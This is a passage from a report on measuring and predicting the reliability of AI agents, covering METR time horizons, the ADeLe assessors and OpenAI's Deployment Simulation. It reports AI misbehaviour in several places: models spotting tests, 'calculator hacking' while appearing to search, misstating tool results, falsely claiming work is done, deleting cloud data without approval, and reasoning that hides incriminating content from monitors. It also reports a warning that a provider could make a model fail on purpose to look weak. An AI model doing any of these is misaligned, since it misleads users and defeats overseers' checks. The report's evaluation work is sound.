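| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

Neither column is a measurement. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer, and he calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". More data would help, but ruling out a 1% failure rate would take 299 straight successes on tasks of one length, and METR's 2025 suite had 170 tasks of all lengths.

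Individual models can depart from both curves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. With a constant chance of failure, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and on the Weibull curve about 44. The measured 80% horizon was no better than those of older models, so someone who needed 80% success would have gained almost nothing from the record 50% horizon.

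A horizon measured on one set of tasks may also be a poor predictor of success on another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a constant chance of failure per hour would succeed on about 93% of three-hour tasks. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

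It is also unclear whether the chance of failure really falls during a task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent's chance of failure stays constant throughout each task, but its 50% horizon is one hour on the hard half of its tasks and ten hours on the easy half. It gets through the first hour on 72% of all tasks, and through the second hour on 78% of those that remain. The overall failure rate falls only because more of the hard tasks than the easy ones failed in the first hour.

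Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the chance of failure stays constant during a task, doing a one-hour task twice is as risky as doing a two-hour task once, so the horizon for succeeding twice should be half the ordinary horizon. If the chance falls during a task, it should be half or less. Ruiqi Zhao found that it was more than half for five leading models in an older release of METR's data, which counts against a constant or falling chance of failure. The result depends on several assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and in a newer release it changed with the method of estimating how long tasks take humans.

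Another possibility is that the time a task takes humans is only a loose measure of its difficulty, so that agents solve some tasks every time and others never, whatever their length. Ruiqi Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous (all successes or all failures), whereas about 60% would have been if the runs were independent. On this evidence, METR's agents look more consistent than Princeton's, though the tasks and the numbers of runs differ. A task's length alone is a poor guide to whether to delegate it.

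### Whether better models make reliability redundant

Even with horizons doubling every few months, reliability is still worth measuring, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that sufficiently capable models would be reliable, since a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can state 100% confidence and be right. But they argue that current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

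The objection is stronger for consistency than they acknowledge. An agent with 99% accuracy can't score below (2 × 0.99 - 1)^2 = 0.96 on outcome consistency, however its failures are distributed, so at that level the measure adds almost no information. The objection is much weaker for safety, because the remaining 1% could be misnamed folders or deleted databases. It is also weak for robustness, since 99% on a benchmark doesn't guarantee 99% with customers who write differently.

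Waiting for better models could still be a reasonable plan for someone who isn't in a hurry. Ord calculated in 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months, that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. Horizons now double every 3.6 months. If that trend continues and the shape of the curve stays the same, the lag is about 22 months with a constant chance of failure and about three years with the Weibull curve.

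Rabanser and colleagues propose that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. A programmer who reviews each suggestion from a coding assistant can discard the bad ones, which helps explain why such assistants spread despite their errors. An agent that issues refunds unattended has no such check. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a restricted trial into full service, and leave the thresholds to future standards for each field.

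The principle is sound, but it makes the requirement depend on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and its reviewer misses the same share of errors as the volunteers in the 2024 Nature study (10% to 40%). Between 1% and 4% of all its results would then be errors that had passed review. A deployer who relaxes the requirement because a person is checking should measure how many errors that person catches.

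Deployers can also adjust an agent's autonomy. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access like an untrusted account's, with limits the agent cannot waive. An airline might let its agent propose any refund but require approval before it pays out $50 or more. The agent would miscalculate refunds just as often, but each unreviewed mistake would cost less than $50.

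## Predicting success on a single task from what the task demands

A $50 approval limit caps the cost of an agent's mistakes, but it applies equally to routine and baffling refunds. A deployer could also predict how likely the agent is to get each task right, and give the doubtful ones to a person. For a payment or a deletion, the deployer has to make that prediction before the agent starts.

An assessor can supply it. A developer gives a model many test tasks, records which ones it gets right, and trains a second, usually much simpler, model on the results. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, write the assessor as an estimate of a probability:

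R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

Here π describes the system, μ describes the task, and R is the system's score on the task. If the score is pass or fail, the assessor outputs the chance of a pass. A model can also estimate its own chances, but *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested overestimated its success on coding tasks.

### The case for predictable failures

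*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. Its central idea is the "validity envelope", the range of conditions in which users can expect a system to work. A system that often fails can still be useful if its users know the limits of that range.

Suppose a benefits office is choosing between two models that read claimants' letters. One misreads 5% of letters, with no pattern anyone can find. The other misreads every letter that concerns more than one claimant, which is 15% of them, and no others. Out of 1,000 letters, the first model misreads 50, and staff can find those only by rereading all of them. With the second, staff can read the 150 letters about multiple claimants themselves and leave the other 850 to the model, which reads them without error.

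Real failures rarely follow such a clear pattern, and the second model loses its advantage if the office has nobody to read the 150 letters. Predictability alone also doesn't make a model useful, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends weighing predictability against performance. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest for AI agents, an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru, but its results were much harder to predict, so a cautious user might prefer Juohmaru.

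The gain from an assessor can be modest. In the same contest, predicting each agent's success from its average alone gave a Brier score of 0.176. Adding the three most relevant features of the task (the size of the reward, its distance and its position) improved the score only to 0.154.

### How ADeLe describes tasks and models

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each task by the abilities it demands, using a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). An assessor that works from a task's raw text instead may learn quirks of wording that don't help it predict success on other tasks. The team includes several researchers from the 2024 *Nature* study of easy questions.

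ADeLe has 18 rubrics, each rating one demand from 0 (none) to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people think, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. Length has its own scale because ten easy additions are harder to get entirely right than one, although none takes more skill. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can meet a level-2 demand, one in a hundred can meet a level-3 demand, and so on. A nineteenth number records how hard it is to guess the answer, and is 75% for a question with four options.

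The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 public benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. On a sample of questions, its ratings closely matched the ratings five people had agreed on, though all five had co-written the paper.

The researchers then run a model on the rated questions. For each scale, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, plot the model's success rate at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

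A model's ability score is more stable than its average score. Llama got 62% of the natural-science questions right. If the testers had included each level-5 question 500 times, its average would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3. With that ability, it would still fail almost half the time at level 4. In a high-risk use, the level at which a model is dependable could be far below its ability score.

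Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model whose abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The model exceeds the demands on three scales but is two levels short on the second, so they predict that it will fail and can explain why. They can also ask what would change the prediction, such as lowering the task's demand on the second scale.

Turning such gaps into a probability is difficult. One formula in the paper applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(-x)), to each ability minus the matching demand, and then averages the results. In the example, the differences of +1, -2, +3 and +2 become 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their ordinary mean is 0.67 and their geometric mean is 0.52, so both make success more likely than failure. Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.07, which fits the prediction. But with 18 scales, multiplying would give a model two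 levels above every demand only a 10% chance of success.

The researchers therefore train a classifier for each model to estimate its chance of success on a task from the task's 19 numbers. Each classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and takes about four seconds to train on a laptop processor. On familiar kinds of tasks, the classifiers have an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the best version of the formula.

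### How well the predictions carry over

The researchers built assessors for 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, ranging from Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to o1, which got 84%. They compared three kinds of assessor. One used the demand ratings. Another used the average of the question's word embeddings, which are numerical codes for words. The third was a small Llama model that they fine-tuned for 300 hours on a graphics processor to predict success from the question's text.

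The researchers tested each assessor on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks left out of its training, and finally on whole benchmarks left out of its training. The last test most resembles a hospital or benefits office bringing its own kind of work. The table gives the average AUROC, with the average calibration error in brackets, and both averages give more weight to the more accurate models. The researchers calculated calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bands and averaging the gap between predicted and actual success.

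| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Held-out tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Held-out benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model separates successes from failures as well as the demand ratings do. The ratings have an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, where word embeddings do slightly worse than guessing. For GPT-4o, the embeddings' AUROC on held-out benchmarks was 0.40, so they ranked failures above successes more often than not. They had probably learned which words went with success on the old benchmarks, and those associations were misleading on a new one.

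With only six of the 19 numbers, the average AUROC on held-out benchmarks was still 0.74. Using only unusualness, length and guessability gave 0.74 on familiar tasks but 0.64 on held-out benchmarks, so these surface features explain a good deal of success but carry over less well. The ADeLe Team similarly argues that METR's time horizon, which resembles ADeLe's length scale, has limited predictive power because it is a single dimension.

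AUROC also tends to fall more on held-out benchmarks for models that reason at length before answering, a difference the averages don't show. For GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, it falls from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.85 on held-out tasks and 0.83 on held-out benchmarks. For o1, a reasoning model, it falls from 0.85 to 0.81 and then to 0.71. Between held-out tasks and held-out benchmarks, AUROC falls by 0.05 to 0.11 for the reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. This is a concern for anyone buying a system today because the leading models are now reasoning models.

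Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. The 63 tasks in the collection cover the possible combinations of demands unevenly, so removing a benchmark can leave the assessor with no similar examples to train on. The collection also has few extremely hard questions, and the best models succeed fairly often even at level 5, so the assessor has few examples of their failures.

The second reason, the shortage of hard questions, can't explain the decline alone, since o1's AUROC was 0.85 on familiar tasks despite the same shortage. It could still contribute if the hard questions come mostly from a few benchmarks, because holding one out would then remove many of the failures. The researchers expect that a more varied collection would make predictions on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar ones, but this hypothesis will be hard to test for models that rarely fail.

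### Refusing a task in advance

To act on a prediction, a deployer needs a threshold. Let p be the predicted chance of success, H the harm from a wrong answer, and c the cost of giving the task to a person, including the harm from that person's own mistakes. The system should refuse the task when

(1 - p) × H > c, or equivalently 1 - p > c/H

If a handover costs $20 and a wrong answer does $20,000 of harm, the system should refuse any task with more than a 0.1% chance of failure. With ADeLe, a language model would first rate the incoming task on each of the 18 scales. The assessor would turn the ratings into a probability of success, p, and the software would compare 1 - p with the 0.1% threshold before the main model started the task.

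A deployer could also set limits on individual scales, such as refusing every task above level 3 in applied science, the scale that includes medicine and law. Such limits are cruder, but staff can understand them and tell a claimant why a person took over the case.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an early trial in which GPT-3 models converted untidy data into a standard format. Refusing every task with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The success rate rose from 55% on all tasks to 69% on the remaining ones.

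These figures imply that the rule refused about 21% of tasks, and that about 4% of those would have succeeded, although the assessor had put the chance below 1%. The rule saved money by skipping tasks that would almost all have failed, but 31% of the attempted tasks still failed. A high-risk use needs a much higher threshold, so that the system attempts only tasks that are almost certain to succeed. At that threshold, a miscalibration of three percentage points would be unacceptable.

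### When one error in a thousand is the limit

An AUROC of 0.75 means that the assessor ranks a random success above a random failure three times out of four. For example, suppose a model fails on 1% of tasks, the deployer can tolerate failure on only 0.1%, and the assessor's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width.

With an AUROC of 0.75, the deployer would have to refuse about 94% of tasks to reach the target, even though the model would have succeeded at about 99% of those it refused. With an AUROC of 0.84, the deployer could attempt a third of tasks, and with 0.95, about 82%. If the model failed 16% of the time, as o1 did on the ADeLe questions, the deployer could attempt fewer than one task in a million at an AUROC of 0.75.

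The same weak assessor could be more useful as a first filter followed by other checks. If the deployer refused the lowest-scoring fifth of tasks, it would avoid about half of the failures, and the failure rate on the remaining tasks would drop from 1% to about 0.6%.

These results depend on the bell curves, because AUROC doesn't determine an assessor's performance at strict thresholds. An assessor could also reach 0.75 by ranking half of the successes above every failure and ordering everything else at random. The deployer could then attempt almost half of all tasks without errors. A buyer should therefore ask for the failure rate among the tasks that an assessor clears at the intended threshold.

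Good average calibration is not enough when the tolerated failure rate is one in a thousand. A calibration error of 0.04 is forty times that rate, and even an error of 0.01 is ten times. The calculation also groups all predictions from 90% to 100% together, so it does not separate tasks with a one-in-ten chance of failure from tasks with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

To show with 95% confidence that cleared tasks fail no more than 0.1% of the time, a tester needs 2,995 cleared tasks without a failure, according to the zero-failure bound. If the assessor clears only 6% of tasks, the tester has to collect about 50,000 to find that many.

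Rare failures are also the hardest to learn from. A model that failed on one in a thousand of ADeLe's 16,108 questions would give the assessor about 16 failures to study, and grading mistakes could easily outnumber them. The researchers checked 100 of the automatic grades by hand and found that 98 were right. A 2% error rate across the whole collection would mean about 320 wrong grades.

Some of the remaining failures may have no pattern. If a model gets the same question right on one run and wrong on the next, a description of the question can't be used to predict which run will fail.

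A deployer can improve its chances of accurate predictions by training the assessor on its own cases, so that new cases resemble ones the assessor has seen. But it would have to collect and grade those cases, and many high-risk cases are hard to grade. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, and at a late stage dropped about 12% of questions because two automatic graders did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's answer. Their collection includes only 20 drug-dose calculation questions and 14 diagnosis questions from the medical benchmark they used.

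### Newer models, other methods and official use

Nature published the ADeLe study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The figures above come from the March 2025 preprint. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published work, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This appears to refer to the preprint's AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, but AUROC does not measure the share of predictions that are right. On held-out benchmarks, the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.82.

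Microsoft also mentions that GPT-5, like o1, did better than models that don't reason but still declined as demands rose. The 15 models with published prediction scores are much older than today's best. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that far more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version. In *ADeLe v1.0*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites other researchers to contribute results, questions and higher demand levels. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10 and above. Harder questions would help the assessor predict success on expert work, but they wouldn't show where a strong model fails on easy cases.

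Tešić and colleagues raise a more basic objection to assessors. A flexible classifier can learn that a model succeeds at low and high demands but fails in between, an implausible account of ability. Their alternative, the measurement layout, uses a statistical model in which the chance of success rises the further ability exceeds demand. They applied it to a contest on cooperation between AI agents and found that top entries tended to score well where cooperation wasn't needed. Assuming this relationship between ability and demand makes predictions easier to explain, but it could hide the failures on easy tasks that worry people using AI in high-risk settings.

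Other researchers predict success from a model's internal activity instead of rubrics. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does this for mathematics and coding, using the activity after the model has processed a question but before it answers. This requires access that buyers of closed models usually lack. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) avoids this requirement by running the question through a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and using its activity to predict whether other models will succeed. Both methods can help route each question to a suitable model, but anyone deploying AI for a high-risk use would also need the option of not sending the question to any model.

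Microsoft suggests that ADeLe could be used in policymaking and security audits, but these sources don't report any official use so far. Hernández-Orallo, the study's senior author, has joined the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office, but that doesn't mean the office uses the method. The OECD published its own capability scales in 2025, with levels assigned by experts. The ADeLe Team considers expert-assigned levels simpler for policymakers but less robust than levels based on test results.

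Zhou and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could use the public rubrics to choose which questions to have its model fail, making a capable model look believably weak. A regulator relying on ability profiles would need to run some of the tests itself, with questions the provider has never seen.

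## OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates before release

An assessor predicts success on one task at a time, but a decision to release a model depends on its overall failure rate. In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that forecasts this rate by having a new model reply to real conversations that people had with an older one.

### Why ordinary safety tests mislead

Most safety tests use prompts written or chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Like other debug testing, these tests are useful for finding faults but not for estimating how often users will meet them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives failure rates for OpenAI's models both on these prompts and in real use. GPT-5.1 produced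 hateful content on 15.9% of the challenging prompts for that category, but in 0.038% of its replies to real users.

Changes in the scores can mislead too. GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7% of the challenging prompts about non-violent crime and GPT-5.4 failed on none, but the failure rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

Models can also recognise many tests, and may behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of records from each group of traditional tests. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

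A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks that someone might be testing its alignment. They found none on SWE-Bench, a set of software repairs, although the copy had recognised every test. Such remarks appeared in 27% of samples from tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' wishes, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The distortion is therefore likely to be worst in tests for deliberate misbehaviour, where it also matters most.

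### How the simulation works

Suppose someone sent GPT-5.2 three messages about a rental contract. The researchers remove details that identify the user, then pick one of the messages at random, say the second. They delete everything after that message and have the new model write the next reply.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any it finds to their list, write grading instructions for each category, and leave those instructions unchanged from then on. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply. The forecast for a category is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags, so 20 flags in 200,000 replies give a forecast of 10 per 100,000. After the release, the same grader assesses a sample of real replies, and the researchers compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

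The method simulates only a single reply, so it can miss problems that develop as a user and a model respond to each other. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as help with violent crime, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

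The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were still blind.

### How accurate the forecasts were

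The researchers compared how well the simulation and Challenging Prompts predicted whether rates of harmful content would rise or fall, using the nine categories that both cover. Over three changes of model, a category's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

The simulation's lead is less impressive than it looks. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where every model scored 0% on the test, so it predicted no change. Without that category, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. The 1.5 threshold also can't be applied before a release, because it depends on the outcome. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16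 times.

A release decision may also depend on how high the rate is. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 7 or 15. A few errors were around ten times larger. The table gives some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

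| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting information as true against its own reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. OpenAI forecast that the rate of calculator hacking would fall, but it rose to 21 times the forecast. Assuming that the old rate would continue would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

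Assuming no change was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse on the score the researchers had chosen in advance. It was closer for eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. The average also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Based on the published category scores, leaving out the third row of the table would put the simulation ahead, while leaving out the second would put it much further behind. On this evidence, the simulation is more useful as a warning of large changes than as a general replacement for last year's figures.

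Most of the largest errors came from the simulation's technical set-up. The researchers found this by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, so that only the set-up differed from real use. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause of the set-up errors was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since corrected.

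OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published in July, gives the errors of a later version of the simulation. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for conduct. But because the simulation had changed, OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. A provider that keeps improving its method can end up with no track record for its current version unless it also reruns the old one.

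In the same report, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. At that threshold, up to one in ten unchanged categories will appear to have changed, so one or two modest changes are, for a buyer, weak evidence of a real difference.

Less evidence supports the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found retrospectively that it would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

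### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can take actions. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. When the agent asks to read a file or contact a server, this second model writes the response. It has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time of that conversation, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. It can also run some commands on the copied code and return the real result.

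Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, its coding agent. They gave a judge model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. Without the extra resources, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the instructions for both the imitator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, the judge picked the simulated session 42% of the time.

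There is also some evidence on whether the simulated rates are accurate, which realistic sessions do not guarantee. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about 53% fewer flags for actions at least this serious from GPT-6 Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about use inside the company, since its engineers' work differs from its customers'.

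### A version that outsiders can run

Independent researchers cannot see OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish what they wrote. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and used the results to forecast failure rates in real use. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate.

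For the three models that Williams and colleagues examined, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor using WildChat could get a rough idea of which problems are common, but would often be wrong about which model has less of a particular problem.

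WildChat is least useful for forecasting the failures of agents. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecast errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely related to agents, such as misreporting tool results. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader increased the average forecast error for misconduct only from 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

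Anyone can replay public conversations using models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as judge. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for alignment tests, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This may mean only that both methods detect common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. It does not validate either method as a measure of rare, serious failures.

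### Failures too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A run of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. A service handling a billion requests a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. The zero-failure bound can set an upper limit on how common an unseen failure might be, but its calculation does not include near misses.

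A model's replies vary, so a request that gets a safe reply once may have a small chance of getting a dangerous one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance, p, for every test request, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words or by sending the request many times. They then look at how the highest p grows as the number of requests increases.

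Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of a dangerous reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. If p is the chance of a dangerous reply, -ln(p) has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 10% chance and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 32% chance. A test of 1,000 requests might well have produced no dangerous reply.

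To estimate this trend from real data, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, -ln(-ln(p)), which rises with the risk. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

ln(share of requests with a higher score) = a × score + b

Here a is negative, because fewer requests have higher scores. In n requests, the worst one should be near the score that only 1/n of requests exceed, so the forecast is

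worst score = -(ln(n) + b)/a

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate hundred-year floods from shorter records. It holds for many kinds of distribution, but only far enough into the tail, and a small test may not reach that far.

The researchers tried the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

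*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the forecasts tend to be too high. Fitting a line to ten points and extending it overestimates the failure rate on average, for almost any realistic size of test and deployment. Overestimating is safer than underestimating. The bias can shrink or grow if the true curve bends away from the line.

The danger arises when the test happens to miss a separate kind of failure. Suppose a prescription assistant often gets doses wrong for dialysis patients, who account for one request in 2,000. A random test of 1,000 requests has about a 61% chance of including none of them. The line would then be fitted only to other patients, and the forecast would be too low, because 100,000 requests would include about 50 from dialysis patients.

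Schwarzer and Niekum studied this problem in small experiments. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret, and rare adversarial prompts were very likely to extract it. In an illustrative run, the line predicted that the worst prompt had about a 35% chance of success, but the actual chance was about 93%.

Schwarzer and Niekum then trained models to reduce the error in forecasts of the models' own failures. In the illustrative run, the forecast became almost exact because the model became less safe, with the worst prompt's chance of causing a failure rising to about 98%. In the main experiments, they blocked training changes that would increase a risk, and both the forecasts and the worst cases improved. The main language model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers had designed the rare failures themselves, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a commercial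 model.

Jones and colleagues forecast failures for at most about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, and they drew both sets from the same source. Real attackers change their methods when one fails, and ordinary users find new things to ask. Neither extrapolating the line nor running a larger simulation can account for these new kinds of requests.

### Limits in high-risk uses

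Deployment Simulation counts misbehaviour rather than errors. The third row of the table above includes a false statement only if the model's reasoning indicates that it is false. If a model calculates the wrong dose and reports the dose it calculated, none of the 20 categories covers the mistake. OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a model's replies, so a provider could add wrong doses to the list, but the grader would then have to know the right dose.

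Checking the forecasts after release does not solve this problem, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the measured rate. If it misses half of all errors both times, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are half the true rate. Qualified people would therefore still need to check a sample of the grader's decisions for medical or legal uses.

Graders rely on the model's chain of thought to identify misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so a fall in flagged misconduct could partly reflect reasoning that is harder to monitor.

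The conversations also don't come from the settings where many high-risk uses occur. The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, software that connects directly to the models, and all conversations with attached files. A hospital's system would probably fall into at least one of these groups.

A new use has no past conversations. A benefits office could start with letters it has already received, but it would not know how claimants would reply to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest running a small trial to collect realistic requests. In a high-risk use, people would have to check every answer in the trial before anyone acted on it.

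Even with suitable conversations, a provider needs to leave a wide margin between its forecast and the permitted failure rate. Suppose a regulator allows one serious failure per 1,000 replies and the provider forecasts 0.9 per 1,000. If that forecast were too low by the median error, the true rate would be 1.35 per 1,000. To allow for an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, the forecast would have to be below about 0.05 per 1,000.

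The provider holds the conversations and runs the simulation, so a regulator has to either trust its sampling and grading or get access to them. A deployer is in a better position once its service is running, because it may have its own records. The company with the billing assistant could replay 119 past disputes whenever the provider updates the model, if its customers' data permissions allow it. That would make retesting quicker, but someone would still have to grade the replies. A good next reply also doesn't guarantee that the dispute would have ended well.

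## Detecting a wrong answer before anyone acts on it

Forecasts and assessors predict failures before the model answers. A detector checks a finished answer for signs of error, so it can compare that answer with others to the same question, examine the model's internal activity, or use a second model to check the answer.

### How semantic entropy works

The best-known detector measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed it for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Nature, 2024). For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one attempt and KRAS G12D on the next.

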